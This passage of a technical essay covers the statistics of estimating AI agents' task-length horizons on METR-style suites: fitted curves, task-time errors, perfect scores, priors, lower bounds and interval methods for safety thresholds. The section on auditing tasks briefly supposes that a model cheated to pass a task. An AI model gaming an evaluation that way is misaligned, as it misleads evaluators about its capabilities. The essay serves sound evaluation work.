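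A theory of why agents fail might give a reason to prefer one curve. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human task time, which would give it a half-life. Later analyses fitted Weibull curves with a shape parameter κ below 1, and Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure instead declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a horizon curve cannot support that conclusion. If a system's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, tasks with a constant, falling or rising risk of failure can all produce exactly the same logistic curve, provided the tasks differ enough in overall difficulty. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. An evaluator therefore can't infer why agents fail from the fitted curve and then use that explanation to justify extending the curve.

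The estimate for Opus 4.6 depended less on the choice of curve than on the choice of tasks. Dropping the public tasks cut its 50% horizon by 40%, while no reasonable change of curve cut it by more than 35%. Across systems, dropping the public tasks moved the 80% horizons more than the 50% horizons, and the 80% horizons of most of the recent systems fell. Barry concluded that the mix of tasks is the main source of uncertainty and that reasonable modelling choices generally stay inside METR's published intervals. The second conclusion is true but not very demanding, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

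### When human time and AI difficulty part company

All the curves with a formula treat equal ratios of human time as equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and let METR's results for 26 AI systems determine how difficulty rises with human time. Their Model 1 is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(d)$$

where α belongs to the system and β is a slope shared by all systems. The new part is *f*, a flexible curve that converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty for AI. It can be steep in one place and nearly flat in another, but it can never fall. All systems share the same *f*, which makes this different from the splines Barry tried. Barry fitted a separate spline to each system, and those did not beat the shared slope.

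Model 2, which gives repeated runs less weight, also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty is *f*(*d*) plus a random amount shared by its family and another specific to the task. Nguyen and Fithian average over these random amounts to get a success curve, as if drawing a new task from a new family.

The fitted conversion is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. A small improvement could therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would require a much larger one.

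Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on families left out of the fit. Both models did better than the shared slope on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. For the strongest systems, all three curves nearly coincided.

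That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all three curves rely on the same results and they agree about long tasks partly because all three are straight lines there. Even the flexible one is a natural spline, which continues as a straight line past its last data point. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no prior reason to expect the relation to stay straight beyond 30 hours. It could have another flat stretch or a steep one, and the usual checks on a linear model would not reveal it.

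The same capability can give very different horizons, depending on how quickly difficulty rises with task length. Suppose a system solves 55% of 30-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success keep falling by 0.5 per doubling of task length, its horizon is about 40 hours. If difficulty flattens out and the rate drops to 0.1, the horizon is about 120 hours. If difficulty becomes steeper and the rate rises to 1, the horizon is about 34 hours.

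Nguyen and Fithian also noticed that, on a common scale, METR's published horizons match Model 2's ability scores almost perfectly, and more closely than Model 2's own horizons do. Their explanation is that a straight-line fit uses a system's results on every task, so it can measure general ability well even where it converts that ability into hours badly. An evaluator might then trust the ranking of two strong systems but have little idea how many hours of human work either horizon represents.

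### An average task or a random one

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) fitted a Bayesian model that also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss tried four shapes for the model's trend in ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), two kinds of accelerating growth, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the existing results about equally well.

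The four trends gave very different forecasts. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the quadratic trend, one of the accelerating ones, in November 2027. That 10-month gap grew to 31 months for a horizon of 125 years. The trend that levels off almost never reached one month. Moss also tried a trend that goes to infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed that date from the model's initial assumption. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied that results going back to 2019 would favour the straight line or something slightly faster. Moss added the older results, and the four fits still scored about the same. Extrapolating over calendar time therefore has the same problem as extrapolating over task length.

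Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. The claim rests on a distinction between two meanings of 80%. What Moss calls the typical horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the system's average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%. At 50% the two horizons are equal, because the harder tasks lower the average as much as the easier ones raise it. At 80% the harder tasks have more effect, because a success rate that is already high can fall further than it can rise.

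The effect on the slope is easy to approximate. If difficulties at a given length have a standard deviation of *s* doublings, the curve for a random task has roughly the slope

$$b_{\text{marginal}} \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{1+0.35\,b^2s^2}}$$

If the slope is 1 for tasks of average difficulty and the spread is three doublings, the slope for a random task is about 0.5. The 50% horizon is then about 7 times as long as the 80% horizon, rather than about 2.6 times.

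Moss estimated a much larger spread, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a marginal 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes. Its typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes, and METR's estimate was about 15. Moss took METR's figures to be typical horizons. Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length together, so the spread has already flattened the curve's slope and METR's figures are closer to marginal horizons. Moss conceded that calling them typical was wrong, but did not accept that a fit can give the marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over the spread.

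Their numbers still differed for a later system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, for which Kwa read Moss's marginal 80% horizon as 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. Barry's separate Bayesian model also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had treated experts' estimates of task length as if they were as accurate as measured times. Errors in the estimates would then look like real differences in difficulty, which would increase the spread and shorten the marginal horizon.

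METR is probably right in this dispute. An 80% horizon of 5 or 42 minutes falls where there are plenty of tasks, so an evaluator can check it against observed success rates, which isn't possible for a 50% horizon beyond the last task. Local regression is nearly such a check, and it put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 from the logistic curve. A tenfold error should have been visible in that comparison.

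### When the ratings of the hardest items are wrong

The analysis so far has treated the human times as known. This is least safe for the longest tasks, because METR relied on estimates for most of them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports, for example, that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

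Errors of this kind do not cancel out at the top of a test. A suite has many medium-length tasks and few long ones, so more medium tasks get ratings that are too high and end up among the longest than long tasks get ratings that are too low and drop out. The tasks with the highest ratings are therefore, on average, shorter than they appear. If errors are log-normal with variance σ² on the log scale, the expected true log-length of a task with rated log-length *r* is

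$$r + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dr}\log f(r)$$

where *f* is the density of ratings. Near the top of a test the density is falling, so the correction is negative.

The invented test has 30 four-hour tasks and 10 sixteen-hour ones. If those lengths were experts' estimates with as much error as Barry found in METR's, tasks rated at 16 hours would take about 7 hours on average. Some of a strong system's successes on "16-hour" tasks would then be successes on much shorter tasks, and its estimated horizon would be too long. If each length were instead the average of four timings, tasks rated at 16 hours would take about 14 hours on average. Random errors in length also weaken the relation between length and success, which flattens the fitted slope. For a strong system, the flatter slope also raises the 50% horizon, but it lowers the 80% horizon.

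Barry tried two ways of estimating the size of the bias. The simpler one lowered every rating above eight hours to eight. Recent systems' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Barry took this as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks do not explain the long horizons. This is some evidence, but with ratings capped at eight hours, any horizon above eight comes entirely from extending the curve past the longest task. The cap also doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task rated at six.

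The other way was simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, a method for measurements with a known amount of error. Nobody can remove the errors from the task lengths, but an evaluator can add more, see what happens to the horizon, and project the effect backwards to a test with no errors. Barry did it in four steps:

1. Set the size of the existing errors. On the natural-log scale, Barry used a standard deviation of 0.78 for one successful timing, divided by √*n* for the average of *n* timings, and 1.05 for an expert's estimate. The 66 shortest tasks got no error.
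2. Choose a multiplier λ, add random errors with λ times the existing variance to the task lengths, and refit the horizon. Repeat this for 200 simulated datasets at each value of λ.
3. Fit a curve exp(*k*λ) to the ratio of the new horizons to the original one.
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for taking away the errors already present, and multiply the original horizon by exp(−*k*).

For Opus 4.6 and the standard logistic curve, the last step reduced the horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The corresponding *k* is about 0.45, so doubling the error variance would lengthen the horizon by more than half on average. The table gives Barry's adjusted figures for several curves. The unadjusted figures, except METR's 12 hours, are calculated from the adjusted ones and the percentage changes.

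| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 50%, adjusted | 80% horizon | 80%, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
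| Local regression | not given | no reliable result | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 23 min |

After the adjustment, the four parametric curves give 50% estimates within about an hour of each other. The shared-slope estimate, which had been the lowest, hardly changed. This supports the view that the standard fit made Opus 4.6's slope too shallow and that errors in task length were part of the reason. Local regression gave no usable 50% estimate because, with extra errors added, some of its curves never fell to 50%.

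Barry estimated that the reduction for the logistic curve was probably 25 to 40%, but warned against relying on that estimate. Adding as much error as the data already contained had effects ranging from none to a 150% increase, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. SIMEX itself extrapolates from tests with more error to a test with none, and it depends on assuming the right distribution for the error. In a comment on Moss's analysis, Tomas Korenblit reported that the human times contain far more extreme values than the log-normal distribution Barry assumed would produce, and that a heavier-tailed distribution fitted them much better.

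Several of these changes move the estimate in the same direction, so an evaluator should also look at them together. When the fit uses only the private tasks and applies the SIMEX adjustment, Barry's logistic curves and the Weibull curve put Opus 4.6's horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. This is at the very bottom of the published interval, although each change on its own leaves the estimate well inside it.

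Accounting for failed human attempts raises the estimate, whereas SIMEX lowers it. METR's average task times leave out people who were still struggling when they stopped. The task contributor describes an extreme case in which a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours gets about the same rating as one that takes 1 to 100, because only the quick successes on the second task enter its average. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 counted failed attempts and raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If both this correction and SIMEX applied to Opus 4.6 and could be multiplied, the result would be between 23% below METR's estimate and 10% above it. Nobody has fitted them together, so this is only a rough indication that METR's 12 hours might hold up because two sizeable errors offset each other.

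The reanalysis also included the random uncertainty in human times when calculating the horizons' intervals, which widened them by only 14%. Random errors partly average out over many tasks, but an error that affects all tasks in the same direction does not. When ErnestScribbler shifted all the human times by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons moved up or down by a factor of 2.3.

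The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change their growth rate, so the trend in METR's chart is more reliable than any single point. An error that grows with task length would still affect the trend. METR might, for example, have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. Comparing one system with a fixed safety threshold depends on the horizon itself, so even an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number would affect the comparison.

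### Refits to run and report

METR's suite has changed since March 2026 (a November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix on how METR estimates difficulty), so the figures for Opus 4.6 do not carry over to newer systems. The checks still apply to those systems, and all of them use results the evaluator already has. The horizon from each check belongs next to the main estimate, but the spread among these horizons is not a confidence interval. Every refit with a formula extends some curve past the last task, so the refits could all agree and all be wrong. Averaging them, as toxicologists often do, would not change that.

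- Refit with every failure on the easiest tasks turned into a success. If the estimate falls, it depends on how the system did on easy tasks.
- Refit with one slope shared by all systems, and report the system's own slope next to it.
- Refit with at least two other curves that fit about equally well inside the range, such as a Weibull and a probit curve, and give each one's success rate at the task length that matters for the decision.
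- Refit without each family of tasks in turn, without each source of tasks, and without the public tasks.
- Refit using only tasks with measured human times, then with a cap on the longest ratings, and then with failed human attempts included.
- Combine the reasonable changes that move the estimate in the same direction, and report the result even if it falls outside the interval.
- Publish the success rate in each band of task lengths, with the number of independent tasks behind it and no curve at all.

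## Handling perfect and near-perfect scores

None of these refits helps when a system passes every item. With no failures in the record, the log-likelihood of an ability *a* is

$$L(a) = -\sum_i \ln\big(1+e^{-b(a-d_i)}\big)$$

Every term in *L* gets closer to zero as *a* increases, so *L* keeps rising and never reaches a maximum. On the invented test of 150 tasks, with a slope of 0.5 per doubling, a system with a 256-hour horizon would pass every task about 2% of the time. This probability rises to 22% for a 1,024-hour horizon, 57% for 4,096 hours, and 81% for 16,384 hours.

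### Separation

Albert and Anderson (1984) proved a more general result in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*. The ordinary fit has an infinite estimate exactly when some cutoff in the predictors divides the successes from the failures, which statisticians call separation. Vågerö and Sundberg (2004) worked out what this means for a single predictor, the dose of a drug, in *Logistic regression in three-point designs*. Translated to the invented test, their cases are:

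- The system passes every task up to four hours and fails all ten 16-hour tasks. The fitted slope is infinite, so the curve is a vertical drop, and it fits equally well anywhere between 4 and 16 hours.
- The system passes everything except one 16-hour task. The slope is again infinite, and the fit puts the 50% horizon at exactly 16 hours, even though the system passed nine of the ten tasks of that length.
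- The system passes everything. All an evaluator learns is that the tasks were too easy. In the equivalent drug trial, Vågerö and Sundberg would add doses nearer the effective range.

In the middle case, a second failure on a one-hour task would make both estimates finite again. Separation is mostly a small-sample problem. Vågerö and Sundberg calculated a 12% chance of an infinite slope with ten subjects at each of three well-chosen doses, and a 1.5% chance with twenty at each.

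Software does not always warn users when an estimate is infinite. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) estimated the strength of American basketball teams from 262 games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The standard fitting function in R gave them a strength of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845 and no warning, although the correct estimate was minus infinity. Anyone who took the output literally would have found no evidence that the two teams differed, even though the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games.

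For a system with a perfect score, a program could output a huge ability estimate with an even larger standard error. Someone who carelessly compared that estimate with a safety threshold would find no evidence that the system was above it.

### Penalties that keep the estimate finite

David Firth proposed in 1993 to add a term to the log-likelihood. For the success curve, it can be written with the items' total weight *W* and weighted spread *S*:

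$$L^* = L + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(W S)$$

As the predicted success rates all approach 100%, the weights shrink to zero and the added term goes to minus infinity, so the fit has to stop short of that. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the resulting coefficients are always finite and that the penalty pulls the predictions towards 50% on every item. (METR's accidental penalty acted only on the slope, so it would not have made a perfect score finite.)

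Firth's method gives a finite estimate for a perfect score, but not necessarily a sensible one. On the invented test, it gives a slope of 0.27 per doubling and a horizon of about half a million hours, or 250 working years. A perfect score includes no failures from which to estimate where success starts to decline, so the fitted curve is nearly flat and falls to 50% only at very long task lengths.

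Borrowing a slope from other systems removes that source of absurdity. It doesn't make a perfect scorer's ability finite by itself, but an evaluator can combine it with the estimator that Warm (1989) introduced in *Weighted likelihood estimation of ability in item response theory*. Warm wanted to remove the main bias in maximum likelihood estimates of ability. When all items have the same known slope and the system passes *r* of them, Warm's estimate is the ability that satisfies

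$$\sum_i p_i = r - \frac{\sum_i w_i(2p_i-1)}{2W}$$

Ordinary maximum likelihood sets the expected score equal to the observed score *r*. Warm's correction lowers this target for a strong system by up to half an item, which is enough to make the ability estimate finite even for a perfect score. Firth's method gives the same estimate when the slope is known. Verhelst and Magis (2016) proved in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* that Warm's estimate is finite under all the usual logistic models of right-or-wrong items.

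The manual for the testing program Winsteps compares maximum likelihood with Warm's method on a five-item test in *WMLE = Warm's Weighted Maximum Likelihood Estimation (WLE) = No*. For four correct answers, maximum likelihood gives an ability of 1.70 on the log-odds scale and Warm's method gives 1.45. For five, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate and Warm's method gives 2.95. By default, Winsteps instead subtracts a conventional 0.3 from the perfect score and reports 3.20, the ability at which the expected score is 4.7.

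For ordinary scores, the choice between the two methods rarely matters. Linacre (2007) notes in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures* that their estimates usually differ by less than the standard error. For a perfect score on the invented test, Warm's estimate is about 4,900 hours with a borrowed slope of 0.5 and about 170 hours with a slope of 1.0. A perfect score fits either slope, so we can't use the results to choose between them.

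### Priors and the direction of their error

Bayesian methods combine the results with a prior, a probability distribution for the ability that the evaluator chooses before seeing them. With a normal prior of mean μ and standard deviation τ, the most probable ability afterwards (the posterior mode) satisfies

$$b\Big(r-\sum_i p_i\Big) = \frac{a-\mu}{\tau^2}$$

The left side measures how far the system's score exceeds the expected score at ability *a*, and the right side measures the pull towards the prior's center. For a perfect score, the left side shrinks and the right side grows as *a* increases, so the two sides are equal at a finite value of *a*.

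The table applies three priors to the invented test with a known slope of 0.5. One column is for a system that has a true horizon of 256 hours and gets its expected score, about 146 out of 150.

| Prior | Center | Standard deviation | Estimate for the 256-hour system | Estimate for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 256 hours | Infinite |
| Past systems | 4 hours | 1.5 doublings | 89 hours | 180 hours |
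| Trend forecast | 24 hours | 0.84 doublings | 77 hours | 120 hours |
| Deliberately wide | 24 hours | 4 doublings | 220 hours | 2,400 hours |

If the safety threshold were one working month (167 hours), the first two priors would place the 256-hour system well below it. The priors would cause this false clearance, since the system's own results indicate 256 hours.

Using a well-chosen prior to pull estimates in like this reduces the average error over many systems, because most new systems resemble their predecessors and the highest score in a group is usually partly luck. But a safety test exists largely to catch a system that is much more capable than its predecessors, and the prior makes evaluators underestimate that system. Evaluators should therefore use a different prior for avoiding false clearances than for ranking systems.

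In the table, the prior centered on the current trend does worse than the prior based on past systems. Its center is six times higher, but it is also much narrower, so it places too much confidence in the next system being on trend, which is the riskiest assumption for a safety evaluator to make. The trend prior's numbers come from a forecast Cotra made in January 2026, which predicted a longest measured horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend would have given slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this because progress might have sped up. By early March, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra already considered the software forecasts much too conservative.

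An evaluator who uses a trend as a prior also has to choose its shape. Jonas Moss tried four shapes in the Bayesian model of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and they fitted the past equally well. Four evaluators could therefore each use a different shape as the prior for the same new system and get different estimates. Moss left the choice of the model's other priors to AI coding assistants and found the results reasonable. That seems fine for an exploratory analysis, but a developer deciding on safeguards would need a person to defend each prior. Plotting estimates that have been pulled towards a trend will also make the trend look more regular than it is.

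The wide prior avoids most of the downward pull. For a perfect score, its posterior mode is 2,400 hours and its posterior mean, taken on the logarithmic scale, is about 3,700 hours. But the results set no upper limit, so these figures depend on how quickly the prior's upper tail falls off and are not measurements. Vågerö and Sundberg likewise object that priors in general remove infinite estimates but can hide the lack of information behind those estimates. The safest approach here is to use at least two priors, one wide and one on trend, and to treat a large gap between their estimates as a sign that the capability is beyond what the test can measure.

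### A lower bound from counting passes

An evaluator can avoid most of these choices by asking a smaller question: how low could the success rate on the hardest tasks be? If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of passing all *n* is *pⁿ*. The lowest rate that the results do not reject at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

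Ten passes out of ten imply, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the system succeeds on at least 74% of 16-hour tasks, provided that the ten tasks are a fair sample of tasks of that length. This exact binomial bound does not require a success curve.

Converting the 74% lower bound into a horizon requires a value for the slope, *b*. The success curve falls from 74% to 50% over ln(0.74/0.26)/*b* doublings of task length. The horizon is therefore at least about 69 hours if the slope is 0.5 per doubling, and at least about 33 hours if it is 1.0. These lower bounds are censored estimates, so they can show that a system is above a threshold but not that it is below one.

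Applying the curve to all 150 passes gives a lower bound of about 390 hours at a slope of 0.5 and 47 hours at a slope of 1.0. These bounds differ by a factor of eight, compared with a factor of two when only the hardest tasks are used. The hours gained by including easier tasks come from assuming that a system's reliability on 15-minute tasks predicts where it will fail on tasks that take several weeks. The bound from the hardest tasks alone is lower but relies less on that assumption.

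The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose the ten tasks come from only four families, and a system that can do one task in a family can do them all. There are then only four independent results, and the lower bound is 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. This puts the horizon at about 14 hours or more, which is shorter than the tasks the system has just passed. If the families have three, three, two and two members and METR's square-root weights are roughly right, the ten tasks count as about 6.3 independent ones. The bound is then 62%, or 32 hours at a slope of 0.5. A cautious evaluator would treat families rather than tasks as the independent units, as Nguyen and Fithian did when they put intervals on their comparisons of fitted curves.

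Repeated attempts can instead make the bound too high. If a system makes six attempts at each of the ten tasks and passes all sixty, treating the attempts as independent gives a success rate of at least 95% and a horizon of nearly 1,000 hours, far more than ten tasks can support.

A system must pass at least five independent tasks without a failure to show, with one-sided 95% confidence, that its success rate is above 50%. Four would not be enough, because a system with a 50% success rate would pass all four 6% of the time. The Decoder counted five tasks of 16 hours or longer in METR's suite. For a system that passed all five, the lower bound on its success rate would be 55% if the tasks were independent, but below 50% if any two were near-copies.

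### When one task decides the result

When a score is near perfect, the capability estimate can depend almost entirely on a single failure, and that failure may come from a defect in the test. The instructions may leave out something essential, a file may be missing, or the scoring program may reject a correct answer. If 2% of tasks are broken, a test of ten tasks has an 18% chance of including at least one broken task.

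Suppose a system passes 149 of the 150 invented tasks and fails one 16-hour task. The table compares counting that failure with removing the task as broken.

| Method | 50% horizon, failure counted | 50% horizon, task removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit, slope estimated | 16 hours | Infinite |
| Ordinary fit, slope 0.5 | 1,800 hours | Infinite |
| Firth's penalty, slope estimated | about 70 hours | about 340,000 hours |
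| Warm's estimate, slope 0.5 | 1,000 hours | 4,700 hours |
| Wide prior, slope 0.5 | 890 hours | 2,300 hours |
| Exact bound on the 16-hour tasks, slope 0.5 | at least 29 hours | at least 58 hours |

The exact bound changes least, by a factor of two. Nine passes out of ten support a success rate of at least 61%, and nine out of nine support at least 72%. The standard fit, in the first row, changes most. It goes from 16 hours to infinity depending on whether we count the failure on one task that might have a missing file. Even in the "failure counted" column, estimates for the same record differ by a factor of more than 100.

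The failure itself is poor evidence about whether the task is broken, so somebody has to inspect the task. If 2% of tasks are broken and impossible to pass, and the system would fail 12% of sound 16-hour tasks, there is a 15% chance that a failed task is broken. If the system would fail only 1% of the sound tasks, the chance is 67%. An evaluator who already believes the system is very capable will therefore tend to blame the task, remove it, and get a higher estimate, while a skeptic will keep it and get a lower one.

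An audit should start with the tasks that change the result most when they are removed or switched from pass to fail. For each one, the evaluator can read the system's transcript, run a known correct solution through the scoring program, and check whether any person or other system has ever passed. Someone new to the task can then try it using only the written instructions. This is slow for a 16-hour task, but there are only a few tasks to check. These checks would matter a lot on METR's suite, because most of its longest tasks had no human timings, and many may have no record of anyone finishing them under test conditions.

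The auditors must check decisive passes as carefully as failures. If they look only for broken tasks among the failures, every correction raises the estimate. If one of ten passes at 16 hours turns out to be invalid, because the model cheated or the scoring program accepted a wrong answer, the lower bound drops from 69 hours to 29. Finding that a task's length was overestimated has a similar effect.

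Task reviewers should ideally not know whether each decision would raise or lower the estimate, and they should record their reasons for removing a task before they see the results. If they cannot agree on a decisive task, the evaluator should report the estimate with and without it.

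## Choosing an interval method

When a system fails some of the hard tasks, the fit usually gives a finite estimate of its ability, and the evaluator has to work out how far off that estimate could be. Ability is the fitted line's intercept divided by its slope, so if the true slope is close to zero, the true ability could be very large.

On the invented test of 150 tasks, a system whose results exactly match a 64-hour horizon has an estimated slope of 0.5 per doubling of task length, with a standard error of 0.18. The slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. If we hold the line's height fixed in the middle of the informative items, the steepest of these slopes gives a horizon of 17 hours and the shallowest gives more than 100,000 hours.

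Five kinds of interval are commonly used for this problem. They roughly agree when the estimate is well inside the calibrated range, but for the 64-hour system their upper limits differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### The symmetric interval

Most software prints the symmetric interval, also called the Wald or delta-method interval. The evaluator calculates the standard error of the ability from the variance formula for an estimated slope, and then goes 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. For the 64-hour system, the standard error is 1.78 doublings, so the 95% interval extends 3.5 doublings each way, from about 6 to 720 hours. (The calculation has to be done in doublings. In hours, the lower limit would be minus 91.)

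The method assumes that the ability estimate changes linearly with small errors in the intercept and slope. This is a good approximation when the error in the slope is a small fraction of the slope, but here the error is more than a third of the slope.

As a result, both ends of the interval are too low. A system with a 6-hour horizon, the lower end, should fail most 16-hour tasks, but this one passed about seven out of ten. Even the best-fitting curve with a 6-hour horizon makes the results about 90,000 times less probable than the 64-hour curve does. A 720-hour horizon, the upper end, makes them only half as probable as the 64-hour curve does, so the interval leaves out longer horizons that also fit quite well.

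The lower limit also falls as systems get stronger, when it should rise. The limit is 2 hours for a system whose results match a 256-hour horizon, about the same as for a system with a 4-hour horizon.

### Fieller's interval

Fieller's method avoids dividing by the slope. The evaluator goes through possible difficulties *t* one at a time:

1. Read the log-odds of success at *t* off the fitted line. They are *b*(*a* − *t*).
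2. Calculate their standard error from the items' total weight *W*, weighted spread *S* and weighted mean difficulty *d̄*.
3. Keep *t* if the log-odds are within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

The interval consists of all the task lengths at which the system's success rate does not differ significantly from 50%. With *z* = 1.96, they satisfy

$$b^2(a-t)^2 \le z^2\left[\frac{1}{W}+\frac{(t-\bar d)^2}{S}\right]$$

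This is a quadratic inequality in *t*, and its solution gives the two limits:

$$\bar d+\frac{1}{1-g}\left[(a-\bar d)\pm\frac{z}{b}\sqrt{\frac{1-g}{W}+\frac{(a-\bar d)^2}{S}}\,\right],\qquad g=\frac{z^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{b^2}$$

If *g* is zero, these are the limits of the symmetric interval. As *g* grows, dividing by 1 − *g* stretches the interval and shifts it away from the middle of the items. For the 4-hour system, *g* is 0.19 and the interval runs from 2.2 to 11.9 hours, not far from the symmetric interval's 1.9 to 8.2. For the 64-hour system, *g* is 0.49 and the interval runs from about 14 to 140,000 hours.

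When *g* reaches 1, the upper limit disappears. The slope is then exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, so an evaluator can no longer conclude, at 95% confidence, that the system does worse on longer tasks. Its success rate might never fall to 50%, however long the tasks. On the invented test, *g* reaches 1 at a horizon of about 210 hours. For the 256-hour system, the method gives "at least 21 hours" plus a second region at implausibly short task lengths. The second region corresponds to curves that rise with task length, and an evaluator can discard it.

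The 95% interval's upper limit of 140,000 hours, or 70 working years, is too unreliable to quote as a bound on what the 64-hour system can do. It is also very sensitive to the confidence level. A 90% interval runs from 17 to 7,200 hours, and a 99.5% interval has no upper limit. Between 90% and 95%, the lower limit barely changes while the upper limit grows twentyfold, so only the lower limit is of much practical use.

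### Profile likelihood

Fieller's method still assumes that the errors in the line's height and slope are normally distributed. Profile likelihood instead uses the probability of the results directly. For each candidate horizon, the evaluator finds the slope that makes the results most probable and compares that fit's log-likelihood with that of the best overall fit. The 95% interval contains every candidate for which twice the difference is at most 3.84.

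The 64-hour system's interval is about 15 to 115,000 hours, close to Fieller's. As the candidate horizon gets longer, the best-fitting curve flattens toward a horizontal line at the system's overall pass rate of 94%. The interval therefore has an upper limit only if the results reject that line. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the best fit and the line is 8.5 for the 64-hour system, which is large enough to reject the line. For the 256-hour system it is 3.7, which is too small, so that system's interval has no upper limit.

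| True horizon | Symmetric | Fieller | Profile likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.9 to 8.2 hours | 2.2 to 11.9 hours | 2.2 to 11.5 hours |
| 64 hours | 6 to 720 hours | 14 to 140,000 hours | 15 to 115,000 hours |
| 256 hours | 2 to 33,000 hours | at least 21 hours | at least 25 hours |

Profile likelihood also works when the ordinary estimate is infinite. For a perfect score, it gives "more than 16 hours", because a curve that drops abruptly just past the longest tasks fits the results perfectly. This limit is much weaker than the exact bound of 69 hours with a borrowed slope of 0.5, but it does not require knowing the slope.

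All three methods, as calculated here, treat the 150 results as independent, but in a real suite they rarely are. If some tasks were so similar that the 150 results carried only as much information as 75 independent ones, the variance of the slope would double and *g* would rise from 0.49 to 0.99. The interval for the 64-hour system would then have practically no upper limit.

### Why some intervals have to be infinite

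Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved that, for a class of problems, no method can always give a finite interval and still achieve its stated confidence level. Their paper, *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models*, covers inverse regression, among other cases. In inverse regression, a statistician uses a fitted line to work back from an output to the input that produced it. Finding the task length at which success is 50% is a problem of the same kind.

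A method's coverage is how often its interval contains the true value, and its confidence is its worst-case coverage over all possible true values. By the theorem, no interval in these models can have both a confidence above zero and a finite expected length. Hwang and Liu (1992) explain in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* that finite intervals have a confidence of zero at any fixed sample size, however large.

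The same conclusion holds for the invented test. A record consists of four scores, out of 60, 50, 30 and 10, so there are about a million possible records. If a method gives a finite interval for every record, one of those intervals has the highest upper limit. If a system's horizon is beyond that limit, the method's interval will never contain it, whatever the system scores.

This argument depends on the number of records being limited. The more general problem is that a nearly flat line can cross 50% at any distance. Two systems can therefore have almost the same success rates on every task in the suite even if one has a horizon a thousand times longer, and no calculation on the results can reliably tell them apart.

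The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that a finite interval has poor coverage for an ordinary system. A symmetric interval for a 4-hour system may well have adequate coverage. An evaluator can avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming that no system has a horizon beyond, say, ten working years, but the upper limit then comes partly from that assumption, which the evaluator has to be able to defend.

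An evaluator who uses Fieller's method but reports only the finite intervals can't claim 95% confidence for them. Tsao (1998) showed that, under some conditions, the minimum coverage among the finite intervals is zero. The method's 95% coverage includes the cases where the interval is unbounded, so results such as "at least 21 hours" need to be reported too.

### METR's bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces formulas with simulation. Kwa and colleagues resample at three levels, and Barry's note for METR (2026) adds that METR does this separately for each system:

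1. Draw task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task.
3. Recalculate the family weights and refit the success curve.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the fitted horizons is the interval.

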